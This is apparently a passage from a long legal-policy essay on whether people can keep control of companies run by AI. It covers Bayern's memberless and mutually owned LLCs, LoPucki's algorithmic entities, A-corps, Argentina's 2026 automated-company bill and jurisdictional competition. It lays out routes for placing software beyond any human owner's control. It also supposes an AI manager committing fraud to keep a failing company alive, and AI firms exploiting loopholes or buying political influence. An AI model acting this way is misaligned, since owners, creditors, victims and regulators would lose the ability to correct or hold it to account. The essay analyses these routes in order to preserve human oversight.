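Swiss directors face a similar uncertainty. If they properly delegate management to people, they are liable only for choosing, instructing or supervising them badly. Bayern and colleagues warn that Swiss courts might refuse this protection to directors who delegate to software, and might hold them liable for its decisions as if they had made them themselves. A shareholder could promise to cover a director's losses, which would make it easier to find somebody willing to take the risk and leave the decisions to the software.

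When directors rely on opaque AI, a court can still ask what tests they ordered, what limits they set and how they responded to warnings. Deciding whether they should have rejected a particular proposal would be much harder, since the directors themselves may have been unable to tell. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Corporate Governance Paradigm for the AI Revolution* (2025) goes too far in arguing that opaque AI makes it impossible to judge whether directors acted responsibly because the duties of care and loyalty assume deliberation and transparency.

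Directors' duties are a fairly weak guarantee of human control. American courts rarely second-guess an honest and reasonably informed business decision, and shareholders who sue over poor oversight in Delaware have to show bad faith. A board that has approved every proposal from its software for three years may have lost real authority without breaking the law.

### What is company law for if machines manage?

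Much of company law exists to stop managers from exploiting owners. *Self-Driving Corporations?* (Armour and Eidenmüller, 2020) considers what would happen to this law if machines replaced the managers. Armour and Eidenmüller write that most current AI helps people decide, but later systems may replace people even at the top of a company.

*Self-Driving Corporations* predicts that the first companies directed by software will be subsidiaries with very limited functions. Pell Street might set up a separate company that only buys used bicycles, and let software direct it. Pell Street would still own the subsidiary, and its human board would decide how much money the subsidiary had and could close it.

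Armour and Eidenmüller expect that with machines on boards, the law's main concern will shift from costs inside the firm to "algorithmic failure", meaning unlawful acts by an algorithm that could seriously harm outsiders. The goals people set for companies would become a central legal question. If the owners told the buying subsidiary only to maximise profit, it might treat the fine for handling stolen goods as another expense. Company law would then work less as a service to investors and managers and more as public regulation.

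Enriques and Zetzsche doubt that technology will cure the older problem. *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020) criticises predictions that AI, smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically) and shared digital ledgers will make boards unnecessary. Such predictions compare fallible people with imaginary perfect machines, a mistake they call the tech nirvana fallacy. Somebody has to choose the technology and decide what it should do, and that person may have a conflict of interest. If Gwen chose the software that calculated her bonus, Ruth would have gained little by automating the calculation.

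Some of their case depends on what AI could not do in 2020 and is now outdated. The point about conflicts of interest applies however capable the software is, because a better program under Gwen's control may only serve Gwen better. This argument is weaker once no person chooses the software, but Ruth would then have the same problem with the software itself.

### Leaving a company with no human owner

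In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that software could gain most of the practical abilities of a legal person by operating an LLC with no owners. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out the method in four steps. Suppose Leo owns an automated newsletter like the one in Fagan's example and wants it to continue without him.

1. Leo registers an LLC and becomes its only member, which is the term for an LLC's owner.
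2. He has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the newsletter software's decisions count as the company's own, within any limits he chooses to include.
3. He transfers the software and its computers to the LLC.
4. He withdraws, and the LLC has no members.

The LLC is still a legal person. Leo can no longer change its instructions or take its money, and nobody else has the right to do so. The software need not be very intelligent. Bayern suggests a program that resells online storage would be enough, as long as it has a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit normally loses it. Leo could pay a lawyer in advance to defend the company.

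In the second step, Bayern extends an ordinary practice to everything the company does. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* points out that businesses already pay their owners according to formulas that a program calculates and nobody fully understands. A court would enforce the result if the operating agreement provided for it.

The last step is the controversial one. More than 20 states base their LLC laws on a uniform act under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. According to Bayern, this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can change or remove. New York allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement provides, so on Bayern's reading Leo could specify a thousand years.

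Leo could also avoid the question by creating two LLCs, A and B, with the same operating agreement. He makes each a member of the other, then withdraws from both. Each LLC still has one member, the other LLC, so the rule about memberless companies does not apply. Delaware bars a corporation's majority-owned subsidiary from voting the parent's shares, because managers could use circular holdings to keep themselves in power. LLC laws generally have no such rule, and these two LLCs would not need to vote anyway, because their operating agreements already put the software in charge.

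Another option is to keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join an LLC whose agreement can change only if 990 of them consent. The founder pays 20 members a little more to promise always to vote no. Eleven refusals are enough to block any change, so the other 980 members could never take control, even if they all agreed.

It is less obvious why anyone would give away a profitable business. LoPucki suggests several motives, including curiosity, terrorism, and a wish to fund a cause without trusting future trustees to respect it. Most investors want a return, and Bayern notes that an LLC with no members could still pay one to beneficiaries who cannot vote. Leo could therefore sell the right to the newsletter's profits before he withdrew. Investors could not replace the software if the payments stopped, so they would probably pay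 less than they would for ordinary shares. This gives human-owned companies some advantage in raising money.

### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki calls a legal entity with no human controllers an algorithmic entity. He doubts that an LLC can exist indefinitely without members, but he thinks the two-company version would probably work in all or nearly all US states. He also argues that corporations and partnerships can serve the same purpose. For example, two Delaware corporations could each appoint the other as manager in their certificates of incorporation.

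LoPucki found the law less permissive in the eight foreign jurisdictions he examined. All eight required a company to have a member or shareholder from the start. They allowed that owner to be another company, but five required the owning company to appoint a human to act for it. He ranked the Cayman Islands as the most open to algorithmic entities and Switzerland as the least.

Bayern sees few drawbacks in allowing companies controlled by algorithms, because software can already do most of the same things with one willing human partner. LoPucki replies that the human partner matters because there are things most people would refuse to do, even for a goal they care about, while software might not refuse, and because the state can threaten a person with prison. Software can also copy itself into a new company within hours, whereas a criminal who wants another person in charge has to find someone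 and trust them.

LoPucki's argument about prison is persuasive, since a fine would be the only obvious penalty for Leo's LLC, and it might not deter software that wasn't designed to avoid losing money. His prediction that algorithmic entities would do best in crime is more speculative, because a criminal LLC would still need banks, internet providers and human contractors, all of which the police could pressure.

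### Would a court accept it?

No court appears to have ruled on a company built by Bayern's method. The lawyer Matthew Scherer has argued that judges would reject it. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so in his view an LLC with no members is no longer an LLC. LLC laws also refer throughout to members and managers, and he takes New York's use of "him or her" for a manager as a sign that legislators expected people to be in ultimate control. His broader argument is that a company with nobody behind it would be an absurd result that no legislature intended.

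Bayern replies that definitions do not override a statute's operative provisions. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section lets an LLC exist for a time without members. Virginia lets people create LLCs without members and sets no default time limit for finding one. Lawyers use this to keep ready-made companies "on the shelf" for future clients. The pronouns are weak evidence that a manager must be human, because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

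The shelf companies show that an LLC can legally have no members, but they are a weak precedent for Leo's LLC. A shelf company does no business until it has an owner, whereas Leo's would trade for years without ever having one. A judge could consistently accept shelf companies and reject Leo's LLC.

Bayern also doubts that a challenge would achieve much. He imagines a robot-run LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company. It is unclear what legal wrong they have suffered. If the court cancelled the sale, the previous owner might get back a house that had risen in value, although nobody had cheated them. Even if a court declared the LLC dissolved, it would still exist during a winding-up period, which can last years, while it collected what it was owed, paid its creditors and sold its property.

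But dissolution would defeat Leo's purpose, since a company that is winding up has to end its business eventually. Besides the neighbours, a state could bring the case, as Bayern acknowledges, and so might an unpaid supplier or the tax authorities. These challengers would have practical reasons to want a person they could hold responsible, which might make a judge more willing to adopt Scherer's reading.

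Bayern adds that operating agreements are private, so a founder could hide the arrangement or invent a member. This is a good argument that courts would struggle to stop such companies, but it isn't evidence that they are legal.

The closest real cases involve decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that run a business through software and the votes of people who hold digital tokens. In 2023 a federal court in California entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO after nobody appeared to defend it. The judge treated the group as an unincorporated association, which a regulator could sue, and imposed a penalty of about $640,000. The case does not settle the dispute between Bayern and Scherer, because Ooki DAO had human token holders and was not an LLC, but the default judgment does support Bayern's advice to hire a lawyer.

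### Does banning AI personhood stop this?

An AI system would be a legal person if a court let it own a bank account or sue in its own name. Under Bayern's method, it has neither right. The LLC owns the account and brings the lawsuit, and the software only determines what the LLC does. Gwen is in a similar position when she signs a contract for Pell Street, because the company owes the money and she does not. But Gwen is also a legal person, and a court could seize her savings if she committed fraud.

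Several US states have banned legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny it to animals and parts of the natural environment. Utah's law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

These bans probably don't affect Bayern's method, because Leo never asks anyone to treat his software as a person. They would matter if he named the software as a member of the LLC or tried to give it shares. An opponent could argue that a court effectively recognises the AI as a person when it enforces an operating agreement like Leo's. But courts routinely enforce agreements that rely on formulas and programs, and it is hard to say how many decisions a program must make before enforcing the agreement amounts to treating the program as a person.

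A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would address control more directly by barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. A court could apply the ban to Leo's LLC by treating the software as the LLC's manager. The ban would be harder to apply to Pell Street if a human board formally approved everything the software proposed.

### A company designed for AI managers

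Bayern's method can hide who is behind a company. *How to Count AIs* proposes A-corps, and a public register would name each one's human owner so that an injured person could find out who is behind it.

The register would also let outsiders check whether an AI was acting for the company. If Pell Street became an A-corp, its AI manager would hold a master key and could issue limited permissions to other AIs. One AI might be allowed to spend up to $100 on a bicycle, and another to read the accounts but not change them. A seller's computer could check a permission against the register in a fraction of a second, so a $150 purchase by the first AI would fail.

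Any action carrying a valid key would legally be Pell Street's own. Companies can sometimes escape a contract when an employee has acted far outside their job, but Pell Street could not escape one by saying that one of its AIs had misunderstood its instructions. The manager would have a reason to be careful about which AIs it trusted, since their mistakes would cost the company money that the manager needed for its own goals.

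*How to Count AIs* argues that governments should eventually require AI agents to use A-corps when they deal with the public. If A-corps were optional, sellers of illegal goods would willingly trade with anonymous AIs, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle would have had no chance to check its credentials. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise DAOs as legal entities, which is a partial precedent for the proposal.

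An A-corp would protect Ruth's formal authority better than her real authority. She could take out all the money as dividends and close the company, and the AI manager would have no legal right to stop her. But the manager would hold the master key, and anything it signed before she acted would bind the company. *How to Count AIs* suggests that an owner might let a successful AI manager spend some of the company's resources on its own goals, as a kind of salary. Ruth might agree for the same reason she would pay a talented human manager well, but some of the profits would then go to an aim she did not choose.

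### Can owners use software to escape responsibility?

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots the legal status of "electronic persons", which would make the robots themselves responsible for damage they caused. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) argued against such proposals in *Of, for, and by the People*, warning that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from the consequences of their own conduct, and that victims might be able to sue only a machine with no money.

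An ordinary company can provide much the same protection. LoPucki points out that a founder could give software a general goal, such as making as much money as possible, then transfer it to a company and give up control. If the software later arranged a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended it. They might still convict the founder of recklessness, a lesser charge, for launching the software.

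A-corps would make the owner easy to find, but *How to Count AIs* would still normally give that owner limited liability, arguing that punishing people for harm they could not practicably have prevented does nothing to deter it. Courts could still hold an owner personally liable if the owner had given the company far too little money, used it for fraud or ordered the wrongdoing. People who negligently built a dangerous system would also remain liable.

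This overlooks that owners can always take the precaution of not launching the company. Suppose an owner puts $10,000 into an A-corp that will pay her $15,000 in profit over a year but has a 10% chance of causing $200,000 of harm that she cannot foresee in detail. The expected harm is $20,000, which is more than the profit. With limited liability, she can lose only the $10,000 she invested, so her expected loss is $1,000 and she is $14,000 better off on average. If she were liable for all the harm, she would expect to lose $5,000 overall and would not start the business.

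*How to Count AIs* leaves room for stricter rules, including unlimited liability, if experience shows that owners need them. A government could also keep limited liability and require A-corps to carry insurance. In the example, an insurer covering the other $190,000 would have to charge at least $19,000 to break even. That is more than the business earns, so the owner would have no reason to launch it.

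## Could governments keep people in charge if one country allowed machine-run companies?

An insurance rule wouldn't deter that owner if she could register the same company in a country without such a rule. Argentina's government wants to let AI-run companies register there. If it does, other governments will have to decide whether these companies may trade in their countries, and on what terms.

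### What the Argentine bill would allow

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to replace its 1972 company law. Days later, President Javier Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, promoted the plan in the *Financial Times*. They argued that companies run by AI agents need "the same legal framework that has underpinned capitalism for over four centuries", according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina*. They called these companies non-human corporations and wrote, in a passage quoted by The Nerve, that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required".

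The government's bill, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), is more cautious than the article. It defines an automated company as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other people for its ordinary operation. Such a company must state this in its bylaws, include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and use its own assets to pay for any damage its systems cause.

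Under Argentina's draft, any type of company could be labeled "automated", and the usual rules about owners and managers would still apply. A company consists of one or more persons, which can include other companies, who agree to contribute to a business. A company can also serve as manager, but it must appoint one human to do the job permanently. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that AI agents could own a company with no shareholders, but the draft's definition of a company doesn't support that.

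The label depends on whether a company has workers, not on who governs it. Pell Street would not qualify while it employed mechanics, even if software had replaced Gwen and the directors approved everything the software proposed. A shop like Andon Market, where an AI agent manages human staff, would not qualify either. Customers could therefore deal with many algorithmically run firms that carried no label.

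The bill also creates a type of company based on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Its members hold digital tokens, and it can leave some or all of its decisions to a protocol, a set of technical and governance rules usually written as code on a blockchain. The company must register the code it uses and report any replacement within 30 days. Its system must link every token to an identified holder, and the company dissolves if it registers a change that removes this link. It must have at least one human legal representative. If the company has to register with the anti-money-laundering authority, one of its representatives must also serve as compliance officer.

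Under the draft, a promoter, the person who signs the founding document, has unlimited liability, but only for obligations taken on to form and register the company, and that liability ends at registration. Press reports suggest much broader liability. The Next Web, for example, describes a human "on the hook for its debts". If a promoter owed a lawyer $500 for preparing the papers and the protocol later lost $500,000 of customers' money, the promoter would owe nothing towards the $500,000. The promoter may not even be human, because the draft refers here only to a "person", whereas it specifies a "human person" for the legal representative.

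Representatives would also face little risk of liability. They would be liable for deliberate harm, abusing their powers, or breaking the law, the bylaws or their instructions, but an honest representative who followed lawful instructions would normally owe nothing for the protocol's mistakes. Managers of ordinary companies would be liable only if they were at fault, and in one simplified type of company the bylaws could release them from some of their duties. The draft therefore keeps people in formal positions but gives them little reason to question the software.

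### Milei's case and Harari's reply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the plan in the *Financial Times* on 8 June. La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei* (2026) quotes him arguing that a human chief executive fears both bankruptcy and prison, but an AI one could fear only bankruptcy and might do anything to avoid it. He also argued that AI companies would be expert at finding legal loopholes and could donate to political campaigns. According to the Buenos Aires Times (2026), Harari called legal personhood "a master key" to financial, economic and political systems.

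Milei answered ten days later in the Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argues that the riskier AI-run businesses are, the more they need legal personhood, because a company has assets that its victims can claim, and a court can fine or dissolve it. AI seems to make it easier to start a business, so he expects more small firms rather than a few giants. He also sees a contradiction in Harari's argument, since an AI that feared bankruptcy would have good reason to obey the law.

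Both could be right about the same AI at different times. If an AI manager cares only about its company's survival, the threat of dissolution deters it least when the company is already failing. Suppose it could commit a fraud that would bring in $50,000 but has a 30% chance of leading a court to dissolve the company. While the company is healthy, the manager should refuse, because the fraud would only put the company at risk. If the company will run out of money next month without the $50,000, the fraud raises the company's chance of survival from zero to 70%.

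Milei's point about assets is a good argument against leaving AI agents to trade anonymously with no legal status. But how much a victim could recover depends on what the company owns, and the draft lets owners set the capital at any amount. The article on automated companies does not require insurance, so victims could bear most of the loss, as in the earlier A-corp example. A court could make the owners pay if somebody had used the company to break the law or defeat other people's rights, but the draft tells judges to use this power sparingly.

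The two men also disagree about the Dutch East India Company, which Milei had praised as a pioneer of limited liability. Harari replied that it burned the port of Jayakarta in 1619, built Batavia on the site and ruled an empire for its shareholders. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a new Batavia instead of a new Amsterdam. Milei is right that the Dutch state had given the company an army and the power to make treaties, which his bill would not do. That weakens the comparison, but it doesn't address Harari's worry that rich AI companies could buy political influence.

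Other critics have focused on who would be responsible. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports the charge that non-human corporations, combined with unregulated AI, would amount to "programmed impunity". El Cronista asked who would go to prison or pay if an AI committed fraud. Alejandro Rodríguez, a former member of Congress, suggested in the same newspaper that AI investment might multiply Argentina's output by six without creating a single job.

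### The rival bill

Marcela Pagano, a member of Argentina's lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, has introduced a bill that would also permit automated companies. But the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* would require every such company to have a person living in Argentina who is responsible for the system's lawful operation, for taxes, and for obligations to workers and consumers. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, managers and owners who had tolerated the vacancy would be personally liable for debts arising during it.

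Pagano's bill would require larger or riskier automated companies to insure against harm to others and to keep records that let a court reconstruct important decisions. A company would have to identify everyone who held more than 10% of its capital or votes or controlled it in some other way. If a DAO operated anonymously, anyone who had in fact governed its protocol or profited from it could be liable without limit.

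These rules would protect victims much better than the government's draft, but they would not ensure that a human was in charge. Pell Street could pay someone in Buenos Aires $500 a month to be its responsible human without giving that person a way to stop the software. The post might attract people with few assets, who have little to lose from unlimited liability, much as the trade in nominee directors does now. The bill would be stronger if it required the responsible human to show, perhaps once a year, that they could shut the system down without wrecking the company.

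The government's bill has moved slowly. Sturzenegger and two other officials defended it before the Senate's general legislation committee on 24 June. Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, reports that Sturzenegger told senators there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe. Opposition senators raised concerns about liability, money laundering, weaker state supervision and jobs. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reports that the meeting ended without the committee report that normally precedes a vote of the full Senate.

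The governing party revived the stalled bill on 11 August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). The automated company was among the bill's most disputed points, according to Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026). In mid-August the bill was still in committee, where specialists disagreed about it (La Prensa, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, 2026). If Congress passes it, the law would not take effect until 180 days after publication.

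### LoPucki's argument that no government could keep control

A few permissive countries could matter a great deal, because a company does not have to register where it does business. LoPucki argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that this makes it nearly impossible for any government to control companies run by algorithms.

Governments earn fees and taxes from registering companies, so they compete to attract them by offering permissive law, a practice called charter competition. A company can usually change its place of registration quickly, by converting into a company of the new state or merging into one it has set up there, and other governments generally still recognise it. A state that banned algorithmic control would therefore lose registrations, while the companies it had banned carried on under another state's law. LoPucki adds that governments, especially in the United States, often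 don't know who controls the companies they register, so they could not reliably tell which ones to ban.

Delaware shows how strong the incentive to keep companies registered is. It collects more than $1 billion a year from companies registered there, most of which do their business elsewhere. Tesla moved its registration from Delaware to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package, and other companies considered leaving. In March 2025, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling shareholder.

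Sturzenegger seems to understand the advantage of being first. When a German Sunday newspaper asked him about the plan's risks, he said he hoped Europe would keep its current position, according to osna.fm's *Argentina Plans Legal Framework for Humanless AI Companies*. If Europe stays strict, Argentina has less competition for these registrations.

But permissive law may not be enough to attract companies. Delaware also offers specialist judges and a century of decisions that help lawyers predict how a dispute will end. An Argentine automated company would have neither at first. To compensate, the bill would let companies choose foreign law and arbitration for internal disputes in their bylaws, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. Investors would still have to trust that a later government would not repeal the arrangement.

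### Which law follows the company?

LoPucki's argument relies on what American lawyers call the internal affairs doctrine. Under this rule, the law of the place where a company is registered governs relations among the company, its directors, its managers and its shareholders. That law determines who elects the board, what duties directors owe and whether the company needs a board. If Pell Street registered in Argentina but kept its workshop in Ohio, an Ohio court would normally apply Argentine law to decide whether the company needed a human director.

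The rule makes business simpler, since a company that did business in 50 states could not obey 50 different laws on how to elect its board. States have occasionally resisted it. California applies some of its own voting rules to companies that do most of their business there, but in 2005 Delaware's highest court refused to apply them to a Delaware company.

Europe had a similar dispute over a company called Centros. A Danish couple registered it in Britain, which required almost no starting capital, and used it to do business only in Denmark, where a new company needed 200,000 kroner. Denmark refused to register the company's branch, but the European Court of Justice ruled in 1999 that it had to. Several European countries later cut their own capital requirements, and in 2008 Germany created a form of company that needs only one euro. LoPucki's mechanism worked here, since one permissive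 country helped to loosen the law in its neighbours.

However, Centros won because Britain and Denmark both belonged to the European Union, and an Argentine company would not have the same right. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2008 that a Swiss company managed from Germany was a partnership under German law, so its owners could not rely on limited liability. A German court could treat an Argentine company managed from Germany the same way. The German rule depends on where the management is, so it would be less clear how to apply it if software managed the company from rented servers in four countries.

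Argentina now treats a foreign company as local if its headquarters or main business is in Argentina. Pagano's bill would keep this protection. The national executive's draft would repeal the law that contains it, and a foreign company's existence and internal workings would then fall under the law of the place where it was formed. Under that draft, if another country offered looser rules than Argentina, companies could register there and operate in Argentina, and the Argentine government would have little say over who ran them.

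### What a host country can still refuse

The internal affairs doctrine covers much less than LoPucki's conclusion requires. It doesn't cover breaches of contract, injuries to other people, handling stolen goods or underpaying workers, and it doesn't entitle a company to a banking licence, a shop lease or customers. A government can require any business that sells in its territory to give certain powers to a human, wherever the business is registered.

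Suppose a human board costs Pell Street a net $2,000 a year, as in the earlier example of lease reviews. If only the country where it is registered requires the board, and moving to Argentina costs $5,000, Pell Street recovers the cost of moving in two and a half years. If the country where it sells bicycles requires the board, moving saves nothing, because the company must still pay the $2,000 or give up its entire $80,000 profit. In general, a host country can keep such a rule despite charter competition if companies earn more in its market than the rule costs them.

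Small countries would have less power than large markets such as the European Union. If Pell Street earned only $1,500 a year in a small country, it would stop selling there rather than pay for a board. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online services based outside the EU to appoint a legal representative inside it, and regulators can hold that representative liable. The representative can be a company, so the law doesn't guarantee that a human is responsible, but a service can't avoid the requirement by registering somewhere else.

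A country can protect its own market by requiring human approval for every major decision at companies that operate there, but the rule does not protect its exporters. If Germany had this rule and Argentina did not, German firms would still bear the cost of complying when they competed with Argentine firms for customers in Brazil. If the cost were high, they would probably lobby the German government to drop the rule.

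Online businesses are the hardest to control. An automated company that sells data to other software, takes payment in cryptocurrency and buys only computing power may need no licence or premises in the countries where its customers are. A government would have to act through the firms the company relies on, such as hosting companies, app stores and the exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. It could stop most large businesses this way, but small ones might escape notice.

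### Finding the human owner

Banks may be a stronger check than company registries. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, defines a company's beneficial owner as the human who ultimately owns or controls it. If a bank can't find such a person, the standards require it to identify a human senior manager instead. Banks in countries that enforce the standards should turn away a company with neither, even if Argentina had lawfully registered it.

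PYMNTS reports that Milei's plan would let shareholders choose which country's governance law applied but require companies to disclose their ultimate beneficial owners. A company with no human shareholders might have no beneficial owner to disclose. It could hire a nominee manager and give that person's name to its bank, which would be enough if the bank asked no further questions.

US disclosure rules have recently weakened. The Corporate Transparency Act, which took effect in 2024, required most small companies to tell the Treasury Department who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. It still required reports from foreign companies registered to do business in a US state, but not about their American owners.

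An Argentine automated company with a registered office in Texas would have to report its foreign controllers, but an LLC that Leo formed in New York and then abandoned, leaving his newsletter software in control, would not. Because of this exemption, LoPucki's complaint about American registries is still largely valid. Since 2018, US banks have also had to ask most corporate customers to name their large owners and one person who manages the company. Leo's LLC might have trouble meeting that requirement, although he could pay somebody to fill in the form.

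Disclosing a company's owners also reveals little about who actually runs it. Pell Street could truthfully report that Ruth owned 60% of it even if she hadn't understood any of its decisions in five years. A register would help police and creditors find her, but it wouldn't give her back control of the company.

### What happened with decentralised autonomous organisations

Governments have faced a milder version of this problem with decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). In 2021, Wyoming passed a law that let an algorithm manage an LLC. As passed, the law required the code to be changeable, and it dissolved any DAO that went a year without approving a proposal or taking any action. Tennessee, Utah and the Marshall Islands soon passed DAO laws too. This spread is good evidence that jurisdictions compete for company registrations, but Wyoming's conditions show that a state can compete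 without dropping every safeguard.

An unregistered DAO may be treated as a general partnership, which is how American law usually treats people who run a business together without forming a company. Each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts. In November 2021, a thief tricked a developer at bZx, a cryptocurrency lending service, and stole about $55 million. Some of bZx's users sued, and in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal judge in California allowed them to argue that the DAO was a general partnership. The judge found the claim plausible but did not decide whether the token holders had to pay.

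Milei cites the case as a reason to give autonomous businesses limited liability. The case also shows that courts can deal with an unfamiliar business by looking for the people behind it. The threat of unlimited liability gives those people a strong reason to register the business and accept the conditions. Neither approach would work on a business with no people behind it, but a court could still refuse to let it own property or enforce contracts, which would make ordinary trade very difficult.

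Despite their name, decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) have mostly been a way for a few people to govern through software. Each token usually carries one vote, so wealthy holders dominate. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, reported in 2022 that in ten large DAOs, fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the votes.

Their record also shows the danger of letting code carry out a vote when nobody can stop it. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for a single transaction and used it to gain more than two thirds of the votes in a project called Beanstalk. The attacker approved a proposal that drained the project's funds, then repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $180 million. A person with the power to delay the payment by a day would probably have prevented the loss, so requiring human approval can sometimes make a company more competitive.

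### Which safeguards would survive competition?

| Safeguard | Can a firm avoid it by registering elsewhere? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human directors | Yes, unless the countries where it sells require them too | A nominee can fill the post |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Not for harm in a country that makes insurance a condition of trading | It keeps people in charge only if they reduce losses |
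| Owner disclosure | Sometimes, though banks may still ask | A named owner may have no real authority |
| International agreement | Not among countries that enforce it | Countries may stay out or agree only to vague terms |

Compulsory insurance is probably the safeguard that competition would weaken least. Victims would get paid even if the company had no assets, and the insurer would have its own money at stake when it checked the software. Insurance could also make human oversight profitable. Suppose an insurer charges Pell Street $10,000 a year if software makes every decision, but $6,000 if directors review the riskiest ones. The reviews cost a net $2,000 and save $4,000 in premiums, so Pell Street would be $2,000 a year better off keeping its board, and competition would favour firms with people in charge.

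The insurer would stop offering the discount if the directors became so much worse than the software that their reviews prevented hardly any losses. It might even charge more for letting people interfere. Insurance is useful because it makes companies pay for harm, whoever runs them, but it rewards human control only when that control reduces losses. A government that wanted people in charge even when this cost money would have to require it directly.

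A government could require any company that sells in its country to be under human control, and define control by the power people hold as well as their job titles. For instance, the rule might require directors to be able to replace the software within a set time, and have inspectors test whether they can. A director in name only would fail the test. Because the tests would cost money, a government would probably start with large companies and those that could do serious harm.

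An international agreement would reduce the disadvantage to exporters. Such an agreement can work even if some countries don't join, as the global minimum tax does. In 2021, more than 130 countries backed a minimum rate of 15% on large companies' profits. If a company's home country taxes it less, other countries where it operates can collect the difference, so a tax haven gains little by staying out. An agreement on human control could similarly let members bar companies that people don't control, wherever those companies are registered. But the tax agreement still depends heavily on large countries, and in January 2026 its members agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules.

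UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These principles cover AI in general, and would affect corporate governance only if countries turned them into rules about who must be able to overrule a company's software.

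Argentina belongs to the G20, which decides by consensus, so Milei could insist on wording that his bill already satisfies. He would probably accept a promise that every company will have a human manager, since his draft keeps a nominal one. Britain has more direct influence over the Cayman Islands, a British territory and the foreign jurisdiction that LoPucki found most open to algorithmic entities, but that influence is limited. In 2018, Parliament passed a law to make Britain's overseas territories publish the owners of their companies, yet in 2025 the Cayman Islands still had no fully public register.
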